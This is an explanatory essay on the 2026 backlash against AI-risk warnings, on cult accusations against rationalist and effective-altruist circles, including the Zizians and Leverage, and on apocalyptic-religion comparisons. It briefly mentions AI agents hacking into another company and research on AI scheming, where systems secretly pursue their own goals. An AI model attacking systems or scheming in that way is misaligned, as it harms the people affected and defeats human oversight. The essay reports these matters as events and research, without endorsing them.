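Hinton had already left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, and several people had since left OpenAI or Anthropic with similar warnings. But Coxon's thread had 173 million views by September 25. Noahpinion suggests several possible reasons for its reach, including the Hugging Face attack and the news that AI had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Dozens of members of Congress called for action, and Andy Burnham told the British Parliament that AI posed risks to national security.

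Dario Amodei then published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for a coordinated slowdown in AI progress. He cited the Hugging Face attack and the prospect that AI would soon improve itself without human help. Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, who had led Google DeepMind, quickly agreed with him.

Some people had already decided that the alarm was a campaign. Parker Thayer, a researcher, called Coxon's thread the start of a sophisticated, well-funded PR operation to help Democrats regulate AI "into oblivion". Musk replied to Thayer that the groundwork for "this psy op" had been laid for a long time (Ough, 2026, *Welcome to the AI doom wars*). Within about a week, Musk had both endorsed the demand for a slower pace and called the alarm behind it a psychological operation.

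David Sacks called the people behind the alarm about AI the "Doomer Industrial Complex", by which he meant a well-funded network that includes former Biden officials. The phrase echoes Eisenhower's "military-industrial complex". Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the coming election and to competition from open-source AI.

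On September 14, Trump posted that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* describes how he listed the warnings with the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. The same day, he phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, and told the audience over the speaker that the robots would not take over. Around the same time, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael said on Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, according to Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026).

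The administration's tone softened within weeks. Trump met the companies' leaders for the signing of the voluntary accord on frontier models, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Wright told Shapira he thought Trump was trying to avoid political harm from fears of AI doom, and guessed that the investigation would come to nothing after the election.

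### What "hoax" and "psyop" would require

These accusations are different, and they partly contradict each other. A hoax is a deliberate deception, so the people behind it must know the danger isn't real. A psyop is an organized attempt to influence opinion, and its message can be true. An "industrial complex" is a network of people whose jobs depend on the problem, and it can exist without lies or secret orders.

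Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Musk and the other critics Ough describes say the leading companies expect regulation to protect them from competitors, a claim that has its own literature and problems. Regulation might bankrupt a company or protect it from competitors, but it can't do both to the same company.

"Hoax" is the easiest of the three to reject, because it implies deception, and the people warning about AI appear to believe what they say, even if they could all be mistaken. Prospect complains that journalists too readily assumed that people who build AI must know best about its dangers. That is a reasonable objection to relying on Coxon about whether AI will kill everyone, since he was a junior researcher. But he is a good witness to what his colleagues believed, and Hubinger confirmed it under his own name while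 still employed there. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies had also endorsed a slower pace in July, before any of this happened.

Thayer and Sacks make a more careful accusation possible, which goes roughly like this:

1. A few rich donors pay for most of the groups that warn about AI.
2. Those groups coordinate their messages.
3. So the public concern about AI is something they have manufactured.

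The money does come from few sources, at least for nonprofits that work on existential safety. Most of the more than $530 million that Justen counted from Coefficient Giving since 2016 came from one couple's fortune. Thayer also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn partly finances. He correctly noted that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are investors in Anthropic. Both men say they invested to help steer the company. Open Philanthropy also made an early grant to OpenAI, so the overlap between safety donors and AI companies is real.

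But this covers only some of the people who raised the alarm. Coxon, Hubinger and the employees who signed the July letter were paid by AI companies, whose money now comes overwhelmingly from ordinary investors and customers. Hinton had worked at Google. The amounts are also small compared with spending on AI capabilities. One of Landau-Taylor's readers estimated that the world spends $100 million on AI safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable. The first figure is out of date, since Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution alone was $160 million, but the gap is still enormous.

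Coordination is harder to establish. Grant records show that a donor supported an organization, not that anyone told a researcher when to resign. Thayer's evidence was about timing. Accounts belonging to "AI doomers" spread Coxon's thread in its first minutes, when sharing most affects X's algorithm, and Senator Sanders introduced his bill to ban superintelligence soon afterward. Some of this may have been planned. People who are about to resign in public often tell their friends, and politicians like to introduce bills when the subject is in the news.

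The same pattern would appear without a plan, because people who work on AI risk follow one another and would naturally share a dramatic resignation from Anthropic. To tell whether there was a plan, Thayer would need to compare Coxon's thread with earlier ones. When Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and declared that the world was in peril, nothing comparable happened. Much the same donors and sympathizers were around then, so the existence of a network probably isn't what made Coxon's thread different.

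**The conclusion** wouldn't follow even if both premises were true. Health charities also depend on a few large donors and coordinate their campaigns, and the diseases are real. What the argument needs is evidence that people wouldn't be worried without the campaign. For AI researchers, the survey published in 2024 suggests the opposite, since respondents had given substantial odds of catastrophe well before September 2026. (AI Impacts, the group that ran it, has received grants from Open Philanthropy, but the respondents were AI researchers in general.)

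The accusation is more plausible when applied to public attention. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, found that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week of September than in the whole previous year. Publicity obviously contributed, and some of it was probably organized. But campaigning to get people to notice what researchers already thought is ordinary politics.

### The accusation turned around

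Tyler Johnston applied the same suspicion to the accusers in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026). Johnston founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for stronger safety commitments from AI companies. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the backlash. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticizing METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities) and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for some time, and all became much more common just after Coxon's resignation.

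Johnston found that much of the activity came from overlapping groups of accounts with ties to the White House and the AI industry. He names the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast, and three advocacy groups: Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. He concludes that the accusation of running a concerted campaign applies equally to the people making it.

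The links between these organizations are useful to know, and many are easy to check. The tweets are weaker evidence of a campaign, because Johnston chose the accounts for promoting the backlash. The share of accounts with ties to industry depends on which ones his searches found and on how distant a connection counts as a tie. A keyword search can also miss people who make the same criticism in different words.

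Software that helps find and classify tweets can also mistake sarcasm, or a hostile quotation, for agreement. With 10,000 tweets, occasional errors wouldn't change the overall trend much, but they could affect claims about a particular account. People who don't know the purpose of the study could label a random sample by hand, and comparing their labels with the software's would show how often it makes these mistakes.

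A thread with 173 million views would be expected to draw a sudden rise in criticism, whether or not the critics were working together. This objection to Thayer's evidence applies equally to Johnston's. Running the same searches on accounts that supported Coxon would have been a good test. Those searches would almost certainly show a spike at the same time, with many of the accounts tied to safety organizations and their donors.

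Johnston's position deserves the same scrutiny as Thayer's, because he wants more oversight of AI companies. He describes the public alarm, which Sacks calls a psyop, as a "preference cascade", in which people who had kept an opinion to themselves voice it once they see others doing so. He concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to publicize their message about AI risk and that any powerful interest group deserves skepticism. He also names prominent critics with no known ties to industry, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and a few on the left who dismiss the fears as hype.

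In *AI #189*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also thinks the opponents of AI safety were relying mainly on personal attacks, chiefly on effective altruism, to make the subject partisan. He is no more neutral than Johnston, but the Pentagon's slogan fits his description because it offers no argument about AI.

Donations and investments are a firmer basis for comparison than tweets. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which campaigns against AI regulation, and later backed out of giving another $25 million. It would be odd for him to fund that campaign if the warnings were a scheme by AI companies to win regulation. Trump has spent millions of dollars on shares in companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle, which is a reason to be careful about taking his word that the danger is a hoax, just as Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic was a reason to look closely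 at what he funds. Neither shareholding is evidence about whether AI agents will stay under human control.

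## Whether "cult" fits

Tyler Johnston's September 2026 count of lines of attack included the claim that effective altruism is a "doomer cult". This charge differs from "hoax" because cult members can sincerely believe everything they say. It concerns how they came to believe it and what the group takes from them. Supporting the charge requires evidence about how a particular group treats its members, but people who make it often don't specify the group.

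### What makes a group a cult

The best-known criteria come from the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton. In the 1950s he interviewed 40 people who had been through "thought reform" in Communist China, some of them in prisons. In 1961 he published eight marks of a setting that can remake people's beliefs in this way:

- **Milieu control:** the group controls what members read and hear, and whom they talk to.
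- **Mystical manipulation:** leaders arrange experiences that seem spontaneous and make the cause look destined.
- **Demand for purity:** everything is either pure or corrupt, and members always fall short.
- **Cult of confession:** members have to reveal their faults, which gives the group power over them.
- **Sacred science:** nobody may question the doctrine, which supposedly has the authority of science too.
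- **Loaded language:** stock phrases take the place of argument.
- **Doctrine over person:** when a member's experience contradicts the doctrine, the member must have misunderstood the experience.
- **Dispensing of existence:** the group decides whose lives count.

In 1991 Lifton gave a shorter test for cults: a charismatic leader whom members increasingly worship, the use of thought reform, and exploitation of members by the people at the top.

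Many sociologists avoid the word "cult". It was once a fairly neutral term for a small group with unusual beliefs, but since more than 900 people died at Jim Jones's settlement in Guyana in 1978, most people have taken it to imply brainwashing and danger. Researchers who tested the idea of brainwashing also found little support for it. Eileen Barker, who studied the Unification Church (the "Moonies") in Britain, found that about 90% of the people who attended its residential workshops didn't join, and that most of those who did join left within two years.

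Academics usually replace "cult" with "new religious movement", but that is an odd name for a group of atheists. "High-demand group" works better here. It means a group that claims unusual control over its members' time, money, relationships or beliefs. Demands vary in degree, and an outsider can ask about them without first deciding whether the group is evil.

In 1972 the British sociologist Colin Campbell introduced the idea of the "cultic milieu", the loose underground of people, meetings and publications through which unorthodox ideas circulate. Small groups keep forming in it and usually don't last long, but the milieu survives. A person can spend years in it without joining any of the groups. If the rationalist community is a milieu of this kind, it could produce several cults without being one, which is roughly what some of its members think has happened.

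### Who calls whom a cult

Marc Andreessen made the broadest version of the charge in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, calling the whole movement concerned with AI risk a cult, including its wealthy donors and some genuine experts. His firm invests in AI companies, which regulation could hurt. He argued mainly that the movement's beliefs resemble those of religious groups that expect the end of the world, but this resemblance doesn't show that anyone controls the believers.

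Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, was talking about a narrower group, the rationalists and effective altruists, when the *New York Times* quoted him in a 2025 article about them. He compared them to cultish religions that get followers to ignore present problems for the sake of a fantastical future. This is close to the distraction argument that AI ethics researchers make, and it too is about what people believe.

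Reporters and police use the word "cult" for a much smaller group, the Zizians, whom prosecutors in several states accuse of violent crimes. The Associated Press article *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026) calls them "cultlike", and a Maryland state trooper wrote of the "Zizians Cult" after arresting three of them.

Academics have sometimes had a milder version of the same suspicion about the research field. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compares how they used to see alignment to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

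Rationalists have long worried about the word "cult". Some LessWrong users began writing it as "phyg", with each letter moved 13 places along the alphabet, so that search engines wouldn't associate the site with the word.

The most common mistake in these arguments is to use evidence about one group against another. A handful of Zizians may have committed murder, but that is almost no evidence of how a university laboratory in Montreal treats its students.

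### Leverage Research, Black Lotus and the Zizians

Ozy Brennan, the critic of the TESCREAL label, gives the fullest account of the small groups in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025). Brennan talked to ten people associated with the groups and to others who remembered the early rationalist community. Brennan is also a rationalist, and the interviewees included Brennan's exes, former clients and the father of a child's best friend. These ties helped Brennan get frank answers from people who often distrust outsiders, though few reporters would be comfortable with sources that close.

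Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs in the community's history, including two that came to believe they were dealing with demons. Some did no apparent harm. Brennan mostly calls the harmful ones "dysfunctional" to avoid an argument over definitions.

**Leverage Research** was an independent organization that tried to develop a complete theory of psychology. Its "Connection Theory" was supposed to explain how a person's goals and beliefs fit together. Researchers drew charts of people's minds and practiced "belief reporting", in which someone resolves to tell the truth and then says what they "really" believe. A researcher who was briefly annoyed with a partner might report not loving them, and then break up. When the theory proved incomplete, researchers tried bodywork and began to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial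 expressions. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. In time many came to believe in the occult, and even deciding who should buy groceries meant working around colleagues' beliefs about magic. Leverage eventually split into factions that fought each other with rituals.

Former members told Brennan that Leverage had no single villain. In the worst of its many small teams, the trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour session might herself be losing sleep to panic attacks from her own sessions. A team developing a cryptocurrency stayed much more normal. The teams kept their research secret from one another, so the healthier ones couldn't correct the others. Researchers lived together and usually dated one another, and Leverage handled their meals, transport and mail. Some of them felt helpless after they left.

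**Black Lotus** was a camp at the Burning Man festival led by Brent Dill, whom Brennan describes as an alleged rapist. It took its metaphysics from the roleplaying game *Mage: The Ascension*. Dill taught that people do everything for hidden selfish reasons. When a follower objected to his behavior, he asked a few others what they thought. If three agreed with the objector and one agreed with him, he sent that one to talk to the objector. He also convinced some people that he was a genius who would achieve great things once his depression lifted, and that almost any sacrifice to help him was therefore worthwhile.

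One former member considered Dill's cynicism more damaging than the sexual violations or the pressure to take drugs, because it took so long to trust anyone again. Another was partly grateful for the camp. He had been stuck in a dead-end job until Dill put him in charge of construction, and he discovered that he could run a team of a dozen people.

**The Zizians**, a name given by outsiders, are a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists around Ziz LaSota. Brennan thinks they turned to violence because of an obscure version of decision theory (the study of how to choose rationally) under which one should always escalate when threatened. Such a policy is meant to deter threats, since nobody gains by threatening a person who is certain to fight back at any cost. But it deters only people who know about it and believe it, and an officer making a traffic stop is unlikely to do either. The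 Zizians also practiced "hemispheric sleep", in which half of the brain supposedly sleeps while the other half stays awake. Brennan admits that any account of the group's inner life is speculative, because it has no former members to interview.

### The criminal cases

Reporters link six deaths to the Zizians, including those of two members. The accusations against the living members are unproven, and Brennan's explanation of their motives assumes that the main ones are true.

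| Deaths | Whom prosecutors have charged | Status when last reported |
|---|---|---|
| A member, during an attack on the California landlord Curtis Lind, 2022 | Two other members, over the attack | Awaiting trial (February 2026) |
| Richard and Rita Zajko, Pennsylvania, December 31, 2022 | Their daughter, Michelle Zajko, with murder | Newly charged (June 2026) |
| Curtis Lind, January 2025 | Maximilian Snyder, with killing him | Awaiting trial (February 2026) |
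| David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Felix Bauckholt, a member, Vermont, January 2025 | Teresa Youngblut, with murdering Maland | Pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors want the death penalty (January 2026) |

Another agent shot Bauckholt. The Justice Department also announced charges against Youngblut for assaulting two more agents (*Seattle Woman Indicted for Murder of U.S. Border Patrol Agent in Vermont*). In Pennsylvania, the district attorney said when charging Zajko that there was still no "smoking gun" (Barmann, 2026, *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged With Murdering Her Parents*).

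Authorities call LaSota the group's apparent leader, but the charges reported against her are about guns, drugs and trespassing, not the deaths. A Maryland court postponed her joint trial with Zajko and Daniel Blank from February 2026 to June. In November, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reported that she would defend herself in a federal gun case. The defendants deny that they are the wrongdoers. The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* describes handwritten filings in which Zajko alleged that the authorities arrested the three to stop them from clearing Youngblut.

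The word "cult" fits Snyder's case less well than the headlines suggest. According to Brennan, he seems to have had little contact with LaSota before his arrest, apart from reading her blog. If so, nobody was depriving him of sleep or choosing his friends. He looks more like someone radicalized online, which can be just as deadly but doesn't involve most of what Lifton described.

### Brennan's explanation and its limits

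Yudkowsky's essays, known as the Sequences, implicitly promise that readers can learn to think better and then join a small elite that shapes the future. Brennan argues that this promise attracts some people who want an authority to perfect them and give them a part in saving the world. They find a social scene with vegan barbecues and no secret techniques. Those who are disappointed are easily exploited by anyone who claims to have such techniques, especially if they are poor, mentally ill or cut off from their families.

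Two habits that rationalists admire add to the danger: "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on all the implications of a belief, and "agency", a willingness to pursue goals in unusual ways. These habits helped rationalists take COVID-19 and AI seriously early on, but they are risky for someone whose theory is wrong, and riskier still when the theory is someone else's. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor, who knew people in both Leverage and the Zizians, told Brennan that rationalists who reject experts "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

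Fear of AI also helps explain why people who worried about it ended up in ten-hour conversations about their feelings. Someone who expects human extinction and can't get a job preventing it may join any project that seems to help. They may also come to see their own procrastination as a threat to humanity and do almost anything to cure it.

Brennan's most useful observation is that the bad groups spent their time discussing psychology and their own members, while members of healthier groups did things at which they could clearly succeed or fail, such as learning to program, writing papers or building a dome in the desert. Mike Blume joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house, when he was lonely, depressed and unemployed. He would get out of bed by telling himself that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He sounds like an ideal recruit for a cult, but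 he learned useful skills, became less depressed, and now works as a programmer and donates to charity.

The evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only ten interviewees and people who agree to talk about a bad group may differ from those who don't. Most of the interviewees insisted that the beliefs had done the damage and that isolation and manipulation only made it worse. Many academics who study abusive groups think the reverse. Former members know things that academics don't, but they may also find it more comfortable to remember reasoning their way into a mistake than falling for a manipulator.

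Brennan also can't say whether rationalists have more of these groups than other people do. One interviewee suggested that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, just dysfunctional in more interesting ways. Finding out would require counting abusive groups in other scenes, such as Bay Area meditators or political activists, and adjusting for the size of each scene. Half a dozen groups in about two decades seems like a lot for a community of thousands, but it is hard to be sure without that comparison.

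### Applying the criteria

The table reduces Lifton's marks to four questions about what a group asks of its members. The answers for the three small groups rely on Brennan, and the other answers are rough judgments. The table includes an ordinary start-up and a doctoral laboratory for comparison.

| Group | Controls contacts or information? | Demands confession or purity? | Forbids doubt? | Is it hard to leave? |
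|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Lotus | Yes, Dill decided who answered objections | Yes, through talk of hidden motives | Largely | Yes, for members with few other friends |
| Leverage's worst teams | Yes, through secrecy and shared housing | Yes, in sessions lasting hours | Partly, though the theory changed | Yes, since job, home and friends went together |
| Zizians | Apparently, since members drop old friends | Unclear | Apparently | Unknown |
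| Rationalist community | No | Some members feel guilty | No | Not for most |
| Effective altruism | No | Some members feel guilty | No | Not for most, but harder for its employees |
| A leading AI company | Yes, about its work | No | Mostly not | Somewhat, because of shares and pay |
| AI safety research | No | No | No, though many share assumptions | No |
| Start-up | Somewhat | No | Sometimes, about the founder's plan | Somewhat, because of shares |
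| Doctoral laboratory | Rarely | No | Sometimes, about the professor's theory | Yes, because of the degree and references |

Black Lotus is the clearest fit for "cult". It had a dominant leader who, according to Brennan, isolated dissenters and exploited followers, as Lifton's shorter test requires. The Zizians may well fit, but too little is known about how they live to be sure. Leverage had several of Lifton's eight marks but no leader whom everyone worshipped, so "high-demand group" is more accurate, though it applies only to some of its teams.

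The ordinary workplaces resemble cults more than one might expect. A fourth-year doctoral student depends on one professor for money, a degree and references, and may work weekends for years to confirm that professor's theory. But she usually has a landlord, friends and perhaps a therapist with no ties to the laboratory, and outside examiners will read her thesis. At a start-up, customers eventually decide whether the founder was right. Leverage's worst teams lacked these outside checks.

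AI companies demand long hours and a lot of secrecy. Until 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements not to criticize it, at the risk of losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. The agreements made it harder to leave and speak freely, and they came from a corporate legal department. But Evan Hubinger publicly endorsed Jacob Coxon's criticism of Anthropic while still working there, which would be very unusual in a cult.

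The word "cult" fits the field of AI safety research as a whole least well. The field has no leader and no way to expel anyone. Its members include government scientists in London and professors who have never met a rationalist, and those who want to leave can often earn more by working on capabilities. Andreessen's charge is wrong about the field as a whole, though it would fit one or two groups at the edge of the community he was describing.

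A particular person can still be in a much more demanding situation than the table suggests. A young researcher might be paid by an effective altruist funder, share a house with colleagues and be dating one of them. Nobody demands any of this, but a serious disagreement could put her job, home and relationship at risk at once. Transformer reports that some researchers in these circles live with, date and talk online only to one another. Brennan advises keeping work, housing and therapy separate and having several friends who aren't rationalists.

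### Warnings from inside, and the replies

In 2007, before most of these groups existed, Yudkowsky argued in *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult* that any group with a goal it admires, even a good one, will drift toward cultishness unless its members keep resisting. He compared this to a house that warms up in summer when the air conditioning stops. He thought people should ask how cultish a group is and in which respects, even in science, where journals may favor papers by famous authors.

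*Cultish Countercultishness* criticizes the question "This isn't a cult, is it?" because cults are not a distinct kind in the way dogs and cats are. Someone who recognizes a dog can infer the rest of its anatomy, but someone who learns that a group distrusts outsiders still has to check whether it starves its members. Lists of warning signs also describe many political parties and corporations. The essay jokes that joining a group of sincere but deluded people, who take your time and money and leave you with nothing, could describe any failed Silicon Valley start-up. It says real cults are vastly worse, with sleep deprivation, hard labor and daily confession.

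He suspected that people who ask whether a group is a cult are mostly afraid of seeming weird, since nobody nervously asks this about a political party's rally. He also pointed out that true ideas can have foolish followers, so calling a group a cult doesn't refute its beliefs.

Yudkowsky is right about the logic, and he admitted that giving people advice about how to think is inherently dangerous. Brennan writes that he has also shown little interest in running a cult, since he stays out of community-building and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. But his remedy was for individuals to watch their own reasoning constantly, and Leverage's researchers watched theirs for hours every day. Brennan's tests, such as whether people regularly leave the house, are much harder to get wrong.

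Effective altruists have also published warnings, including a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that argued the movement may look like a cult for reasons beyond its public image. The movement asks a lot of committed members. It recruits on university campuses, advises people on their careers and encourages them to pledge 10% of their income. But people can stop giving whenever they like, and many churches ask for the same share.

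Rationalists who reject the charge often go through a list of warning signs and show that few apply. Their community has no central leadership, people gain status by criticizing well-known members, and former rationalists stay friends with current ones. Effective altruists have paid prizes for criticism of their movement. Defenders commonly concede one warning sign, that members feel they are never good enough.

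This is a good answer to the charge that the whole community is a cult. It is less reassuring about the small groups, because most of these lists are designed for organizations with a leader, and a leaderless community automatically passes half the tests. The lack of leaders also means nobody can say with authority that the Zizians aren't rationalists. Forum moderators can ban a user and conference organizers can turn someone away, but a person like Dill can still find followers at parties.

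Some critics treat such long denials as another sign of a cult. That is unfair, because they would presumably treat an admission the same way.

### An "epistemic community"

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe the research field more usefully in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They call the overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk an "epistemic community", meaning a community with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Political scientists have used the term for environmental scientists who advise on treaties, so it doesn't imply coercion or error.

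Ahmed and colleagues examined four ways this community maintains itself: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They use an imaginary student to show how these fit together. She joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, chooses a career she hopes will reduce the risk from AI, and goes to work on language models at a technology company. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the community's forums. She later realizes that the people who influenced her major decisions are also influencing governments. At each stage she has learned from people who largely agree with one another, though nobody has tricked or trapped her.

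Although the term is neutral, Ahmed is critical of the field. In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, a podcast interview, she complains that universities and companies "so quickly fell for this hype", and says many researchers regard some of the work as fearmongering and pseudoscience. But she rejects the suggestion that the community is distorting institutions. Its members have set up philanthropies, think tanks and polling organizations, and she thinks they are using these as other interests always have.

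Members of a cult need help to leave. Members of an epistemic community can leave whenever they like, but they may all make the same mistake because they learned from the same people. For AI safety research, the evidence supports the worry about shared mistakes much more strongly than the worry about members being unable to leave on their own.

Transformer gives several reasons for concern. Some researchers publish their findings mainly, or at least at first, on LessWrong. When David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues, they said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy. The slowness of conferences is a better excuse. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, says even the fastest ones take about three months, and that three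 months at the frontier of AI is like three years anywhere else.

Transformer also quotes a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, to experiments on ape language in the 1970s. The ape researchers badly wanted their animals to talk, and they read too much into the animals' signs. The paper warns that scheming researchers, who mostly belong to one close-knit community and already expect dangerous AI, may make the same mistake with AI models. It calls for stricter experiments because it considers the risk serious.

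The field has become less uniform. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes the complaint that the field's ties to effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism excluded other voices. It also reports that AI safety has since expanded into subjects such as technical governance and system safety.

In July 2026, Navaie, in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposed eight norms that would make it harder for a close-knit field to fool itself. Researchers would:

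1. register their hypotheses in advance and release their code and data, except where that would be dangerous
2. report failed experiments, funding and conflicts of interest
3. claim no more than the evidence supports
4. commission at least one independent, hostile replication of any major safety claim
5. maintain their datasets and models so that others can use them
6. publish attempts to break a result alongside it, and reward people who find flaws
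7. keep an up-to-date register of what they don't know
8. label speculation clearly and appoint devil's advocates

As a first check on current practice, Navaie coded ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. With zero cases in such a small sample, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 3.84/(10 + 3.84), or about 28%, so such citations could still be fairly common. A new paper also can't easily cite a replication of its own result, because usually nobody else has seen the result yet. Navaie notes that independent replication is uncommon in mainstream AI research too, so the pilot doesn't show that alignment researchers are unusually insular. A larger study with a second coder is under way.

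The first teams to adopt the norms would be at a disadvantage, since a team that waits for a hostile replication will publish after its rivals. Navaie therefore expects that funders, conferences and laboratories will have to act together.

Outside testing might also have helped at Leverage, whose researchers tried Connection Theory mostly on themselves and one another. The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clearer thinking, tested its techniques mainly on outside volunteers, for about an hour each, and dropped techniques that didn't seem to help. Brennan thinks the center never became nearly as dysfunctional as Leverage.

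## The comparison with apocalyptic religion

When Marc Andreessen and Greg Epstein compared people who fear AI to cults, they were mostly talking about beliefs, not how a group treats its members. Émile Torres makes a related point with the phrase "posthuman eschatology", borrowing the theological word for teachings about the end of the world.

### What the likeness consists of

Scholars of religion first applied the comparison to optimists about AI. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation from the world, longing for a heavenly new one, and hope for a purified body to live in it. He found the same elements in popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and by Ray Kurzweil, who look forward to people copying their minds into machines and living forever. He expanded the argument in a 2010 book of the same name. A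 later summary by Geraci and Robinson adds a sharp division between mind and body, in which the mind is like software that could run on better hardware.

Other writers have applied the idea more widely. *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Singler and Watts, 2024) suggests that AI can be viewed as a millenarian project, one that awaits a total transformation of the world, because human-level AI always seems to be in the future. An essay from the Social Science Research Council describes stories about AI in which a period of upheaval must come before a new Eden, as in many Judeo-Christian accounts.

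Geraci's books were not about people who warn of catastrophe, and the comparison fits them less closely:

| | Ancient apocalyptic movements | Moravec and Kurzweil | People who warn of AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is coming? | God defeats evil, soon | Machines far surpass people within decades | Machines far surpass people, perhaps within years |
| Who is saved? | The faithful, in glorified bodies | People who upload their minds | Perhaps nobody, or everyone if alignment works |
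| Can people change the outcome? | No, God has decided it | Not much, since it continues evolution | Yes |
| How does anyone know? | Revelation | Trends in computing | Arguments, trends and experiments |

The comparison works best for Yudkowsky. He has long expected AI to bring either a wonderful future or the end of humanity, and for years only a small circle believed him. It works less well for Hinton, who doesn't expect a paradise. It also works less well now that many ordinary AI researchers, and not only a chosen few, share the worry. The largest difference from the ancient movements is that people who warn about AI think the outcome depends on what governments and companies do.

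### The argument from failed prophecies

Critics use the likeness to argue that the warnings are probably false:

1. Many groups have predicted that the world was about to end or change beyond recognition.
2. All of them were wrong.
3. The prediction about AI resembles theirs.
4. So it deserves little credence.

In *Engineering Prophecies* (about 2018), Geraci asked why anyone should believe the latest promises when no apocalyptic vision had yet come true. His partial answer was that Moravec and Kurzweil point to measurable progress in technology, which is at least more promising than a vision in the night. He still doubted them, because exponential growth can't continue forever and because Kurzweil was then working at Google on software that suggested replies to emails, which seemed very far from godlike machines. Nobody has uploaded a mind, but the distance looks shorter now that AI agents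 have hacked into another company.

Suppose historians could list 200 clear predictions of the end, all wrong. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the starting estimate of the chance that the next one is right at (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2), which here is 1/202, or about 0.5%. Evidence that is 50 times as likely to turn up if the danger is real as if it isn't would raise the odds from 1:201 to 50:201, or a probability of about 20%. A preacher's prediction based only on a dream would stay at 0.5%. The rule applies only if the new prediction is the same kind of thing as the 200 old ones, so it can't be used to defend premise 3.

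Effective altruists have argued about premise 3 on their own forum. One of them, who had compared worries about AI to belief in a messiah, defined the relevant claims as claims that a godlike creature is coming, possibly soon, and will bring heaven on earth if we prepare properly and death if we don't. Such claims are rarely correct. But the writer mainly wanted people who worry about AI to realize that they can sound messianic, and wasn't trying to talk them out of worrying.

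A reader replied with three other warnings. In 1942, a physicist says that atomic weapons are coming and that humanity might go extinct if it doesn't prepare. In January 2020, a doctor says that a new disease could kill millions unless the authorities lock down a whole province today. In 1519, a scout tells the Aztec rulers that strangers have arrived in giant boats, and some priests wonder whether a god has returned. (Many historians think the part about the god was invented later.) Anyone who dismissed these warnings because earlier prophets had been wrong would have made a serious mistake.

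The reader chose these examples because the dangers turned out to be real, so they are a biased sample. Doctors also warned about swine flu in 2009, and it was much milder than many had feared. A fairer test is to choose a type of warning first, then consider both the warnings that proved right and those that proved wrong.

### Choosing what to compare AI with

The conclusion changes a great deal with the comparison:

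| Type of warning | What happened | What this suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Religious prophecies, such as William Miller's that Christ would return in 1844 | The world went on every time | The warnings are almost certainly false |
| Scientists' warnings about nuclear war | The weapons were as destructive as predicted, but no nuclear war has followed since 1945 | The danger is real, and people may be able to prevent the worst |
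| Scientists' warnings about climate change | The world warmed roughly as the main forecasts said, while predictions of early extinction failed | The basic mechanism may be right and the most extreme forecasts wrong |
| Technology scares, such as peak oil and the Y2K computer bug | Much less harm than many people feared | The warnings are probably exaggerated |

Even the last row is ambiguous. Programmers spent years fixing the Y2K bug before January 1, 2000, so the lack of major failures that night might mean that the fear was unfounded or that the repairs worked. The absence of nuclear war is ambiguous in the same way. If people act on a warning and the disaster doesn't happen, that is weak evidence that the warning was wrong.

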